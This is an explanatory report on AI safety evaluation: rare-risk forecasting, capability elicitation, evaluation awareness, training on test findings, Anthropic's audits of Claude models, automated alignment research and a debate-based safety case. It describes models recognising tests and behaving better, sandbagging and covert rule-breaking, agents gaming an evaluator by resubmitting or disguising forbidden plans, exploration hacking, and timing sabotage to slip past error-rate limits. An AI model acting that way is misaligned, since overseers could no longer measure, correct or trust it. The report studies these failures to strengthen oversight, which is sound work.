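Much of the risk comes from the few most dangerous queries, and a larger deployment will include worse ones than the evaluation did. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large n it follows

−ln Q(n) = C·n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten most dangerous queries in the evaluation. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Here is an invented example in which the evaluation supplies the first two rows:

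| Queries (n) | Elicitation probability exceeded by one query in n |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% (forecast) |

Between the first two rows, −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The forecast assumes it falls by another third with each tenfold increase.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler statistical model's forecasts were too low 72% of the time. The method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far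 off. Most of the experiments measured the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, which is easier than checking whether whole replies were useful but only approximates the danger.

The method assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt to the replies. It can therefore estimate what a fixed generator would find with 100 times as many queries, but not what most of the red-teaming loops would find, because they learn from their successes.

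### Whether the tests drew out the target's full ability

Some safety evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer system. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluator used a poor prompt. Elicitation means finding the best performance a model can give, and prompt search is one way to do it. The loop is the same as in the support ticket example, but the score measures success at the dangerous task.

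A poor prompt can make a model fail at a task it is able to do. A DeepSeek model failed 12 maths problems with Giummarra and colleagues' single-line prompt but solved them with GEPA's prompt. An evaluator who used only the single-line prompt would have concluded that the model couldn't solve them.

A weak search for prompts matters more in a test for dangerous abilities than in an ordinary product, because it can cause a developer to release a model with too few safeguards. Suppose a company adds safeguards to any model that completes half of a set of hacking tasks. Its model completes 38% with a one-line prompt, 46% with the best of ten prompts, and 55% with the best of 100. If the company stops at ten, it will conclude that the model doesn't need the safeguards. Reporting the score at several levels of effort would show that it was still rising.

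As with any prompt search, the evaluation should report scores on held-out tasks. Even these scores show only what the model can do with the prompts the search found, and someone with more time or a better method may get the model to do more.

Better prompts may not help with a model that refuses the task or deliberately underperforms. Developers therefore also test versions with less safety training, because a refusal by the released version could look like inability. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a "helpful-only" version of the model planned and ran a simulated covert influence campaign more effectively than Claude Opus 5, but slightly less effectively than Mythos 5.1.

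### Whether the target recognised the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Let a be the share of test scenarios that the target recognises, f₁ its failure rate in those and f₂ its failure rate in the rest. The measured rate is

a·f₁ + (1 − a)·f₂.

If the target model recognises 80% of the scenarios as tests and fails in 0.5% of those but 5% of the others, the measured failure rate is 1.4%. In real use, where nothing indicates a test, the rate could be 5%.

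In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations. But the model's written reasoning showed that it sometimes recognised it was being tested. Further experiments found that this awareness reduced covert actions, so it may account for some of the improvement.

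Counting how often a model mentions being tested in its reasoning only partly measures its awareness of evaluation. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness that the model doesn't always put into words. Different measures can also give conflicting results. According to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8*, Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than recent models had, while data from Petri suggested the opposite.

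Researchers can also find activity inside the model that represents the idea of being tested, suppress it and run the audit again. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator, according to a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Results on other evaluations changed little. With Opus 4.7, suppression increased deception more than it had in earlier models, AllThings.How reports. Suppression may also disturb unrelated behaviour, so the increase in misbehaviour is only a rough estimate of how much recognising a test improves the model's behaviour.

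A model can also act more dangerously because it believes it is in a test. In the four incidents Anthropic investigated, Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. An attack that would have been harmless in the simulation reached real systems. An evaluator should therefore report how the target behaves when it believes it is in a test and when it doesn't, without assuming the first is always safer.

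### Whether the developer trained on the findings

Developers run these tests partly to find failures they can fix, and training the model on those failures is a sensible way to fix them. But the same test then no longer gives an unbiased measure of safety. Suppose a model fails in 100 of 2,000 scenarios, or 5%. The developer trains it on those 100, which fixes all of them and 40% of the similar failures that the test didn't cover. If the developer repeats the test, the model passes every scenario, but it still fails in 3% of new ones.

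The test can lose its value even if nobody trains on its scenarios. If a developer audits ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best score, that score is too favourable, as a winning prompt's score is, because it was used to pick the winner. Training on many other artificial scenarios could also make the model better at recognising them, which would improve its test results without making it safer in use.

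A report should state when the final tests were written, whether any of them influenced training or the choice of version, and whether a different test generator would find new failures. The best check is a fresh set of scenarios that the developer runs once, after all other decisions are final. If the developer trains on failures from this set, the next version needs another fresh set.

### Applying the questions to Claude Opus 5.5

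Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best scores to date on Anthropic's automated behavioral audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. The system card rates the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low".

An unofficial summary, *Automated Behavioral Audit*, describes how the audit worked for an earlier model, Mythos Preview. An investigator model ran 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenario descriptions written by people, and a separate judge model scored the target on roughly 30 kinds of behaviour. The investigator worked much like Petri's auditor and could write part of the target's replies. If people still write the descriptions, the audit depends less on a Claude model to choose what to test, although the investigator and judge could share the target's blind spots.

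If 2,300 independent sessions of this kind produced no cases of some behaviour, the upper limit on its rate would be 0.13% by the rule of three. If the two sessions from each description always had the same outcome, the limit would be 0.26%. Both limits would apply only to sessions like those in the audit, not to everyday use, because the descriptions target unusual situations.

The best score is relative to other Claude models, so it is little evidence of the absolute level of risk. In July 2026, Anthropic called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the same audit. Although audit scores were improving from model to model, in August the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests, which were not part of the audit.

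Other results for Opus 5.5 were less favourable than the audit. When Anthropic tested it as a coding and computer-use agent without the usual production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. It also responded safely to single harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly on illegal substances. A model that misbehaves less on its own initiative can still help more with other people's misuse, so readers need results on both.

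On evaluation awareness, the system card's overall verdict refers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). The report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, and says that its testing still has limits. Such scenarios should be harder to recognise as tests, but it also matters most for them whether similar material was used in training.

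Outside evaluators, including METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, also tested Opus 5.5 before its release. METR separately reviewed the misalignment section of the August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call the review relatively lightweight and say it was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but the reviewers say it redacted nothing and they didn't change their conclusions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk is low. The review usefully checks the reasoning, but it can't reveal failures that Anthropic's tests missed.

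The risk report also contains a review by Claude. A review by a model from the same family as the one being assessed doesn't count as independent confirmation, but it can be useful. When Mythos Preview reviewed a draft of the alignment section for Opus 4.7, it pointed out that Anthropic had prepared the assessment under time pressure and with less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models. AllThings.How reports that Anthropic broadly agreed.

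### When models devise the fixes

Models can also work on fixing alignment failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes per method and saw one another's results.

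The agents didn't score their own work. They submitted trained models to a separate evaluator, which ran three to five benchmarks and returned the scores. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

It then took the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't get a high score by improving only the easiest benchmark. For example, raising one benchmark from 60% to 80% gives a share of 0.5, and raising another from 60% to 64% gives a share of 0.1. The geometric mean of the two is 0.22, compared with an ordinary mean of 0.30.

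Chen and colleagues checked transfer in three ways. First, they ran a held-out benchmark that file permissions kept the agents from seeing. The highest-ranked method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten problems. Second, they applied a method to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted. Third, they ran Petri audits, in which the trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every problem and conversation length. The Petri audits are a cleaner test than the held-out benchmark, because the researchers had used that benchmark to choose the method for the last two checks. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

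Claude models devised the methods, checked the agents' code for rule-breaking, and served as both auditor and judge in Petri. If Claude models are wrong about what counts as safe behaviour, the same error could affect all these steps. But the models being repaired came from other developers, and some benchmarks used fixed scoring rules, so the results don't depend entirely on Claude's judgement.

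The check on side effects was weak. A method failed only if the confidence interval for its score on a general ability test was entirely below the untrained model's, which required a drop of about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but drops in all ten are unlikely to be, even allowing for the baseline that some of the experiments shared.

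The agents also outperformed people, but under unequal conditions. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, but they could not test and revise it. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' best score is inflated because it was the highest of about 150 noisy scores.

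A Claude monitor detected cheating, and another Claude model confirmed it, in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 produced a method that the study reported as its best for a problem. Agents that tried harder to hide their cheating might have escaped notice, so the true rate could be higher.

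In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the search optimised Petri results directly, the 65% score is subject to the test-reuse problem and is weaker evidence of transfer than the earlier Petri audits, unless it came from scenarios the search had not used.

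Chen and colleagues give three reasons for automating this work: public benchmarks can measure success, researchers' time limits how many methods people can try, and mistakes are less dangerous when the tests are fixed in advance than when people have to judge open-ended research. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour they paid the human researchers.

The third reason applies only to failures that somebody already knows how to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research involves tasks without clear criteria, and that the results may contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss. This could happen even if no agent sabotaged the work. Developers would then be confident that a more capable model was safe when it wasn't. Chen and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion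 to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure.

### A safety case built on debate

Debate could provide a way to judge research that no benchmark can score. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In the paper's setting, an AI company uses an agent for its own AI research, and the main danger is that the agent sabotages the work, for example by faking results.

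The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre. The agent has learned to be honest through prover-estimator debate, the protocol in which one side assigns probabilities to the other's subclaims. Debates about its actions continue to train it during deployment, and a paper has to survive repeated debates before anyone uses it. The case rests on four claims:

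| Claim | Proposed support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy | A proof that suitable debaters exist, and signs that more training brings little | No reliable way to rule out exploration hacking |
| At that equilibrium, the agent is rarely wrong | Proofs about the protocol and trial debates with people | Little evidence on stability or judges' systematic errors |
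| The error rate stays low during deployment | Continued training on debates about the agent's work | Proof that the updates are frequent enough and reach every copy |
| The remaining errors can't add up to serious harm | Analysis of how the agent could sabotage research | An estimate of how many bad actions that would take |

Exploration hacking means a model avoids trying a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use an argument that would expose its opponent. Training would then level off as if it had reached equilibrium. One proposed check is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward hardly falls, its strategy holds up against a better-trained opponent, which is evidence that the prover wasn't exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to get robust guarantees and call this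 a major gap. Accuracy levelled off in Kenton and colleagues' debate training, but that doesn't fill the gap, because their critics were still making false objections at that point.

The second claim has the most theory behind it. Nobody can check all the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare them with the answers from an imaginary debate that explores every argument and counterargument, with a judge ruling on each branch. For this to work, the real debate has to give nearly the same answers as the imaginary one, and the imaginary one has to be right. The 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate has since proved the first of these, provided that arguments are stable. Buhl and colleagues left the evidence for stability blank in their diagram.

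The second step depends on the judges. Their random errors should average out in training, but their systematic errors won't. In the experiments with human judges described earlier, debate improved accuracy, but the judges still made many mistakes. Judges who see only the final branches could also miss a term whose meaning changes between subclaims, and prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent this.

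The fourth claim needs a calculation. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and 1% of them are bad, so a run contains ten bad actions on average. If sabotage takes 30 bad actions and bad actions occur independently, fewer than one run in a million would contain enough. But an agent that could choose when to misbehave could put 30 bad actions into a third of its runs and none into the rest, and its average error rate would still be 1%. The developer therefore needs a limit on the number of bad actions within each run. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop the agent from spreading sabotage over several runs, but it doesn't limit the bad actions within one.

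Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They restrict it to settings where a few errors can't do much damage, because retraining can come too late when a single bad action is catastrophic.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after its developers have built it, whereas established practice in safety-critical industries is to consider hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch, which specifies the training method, the offline data centre and the retraining before anyone has built the agent.
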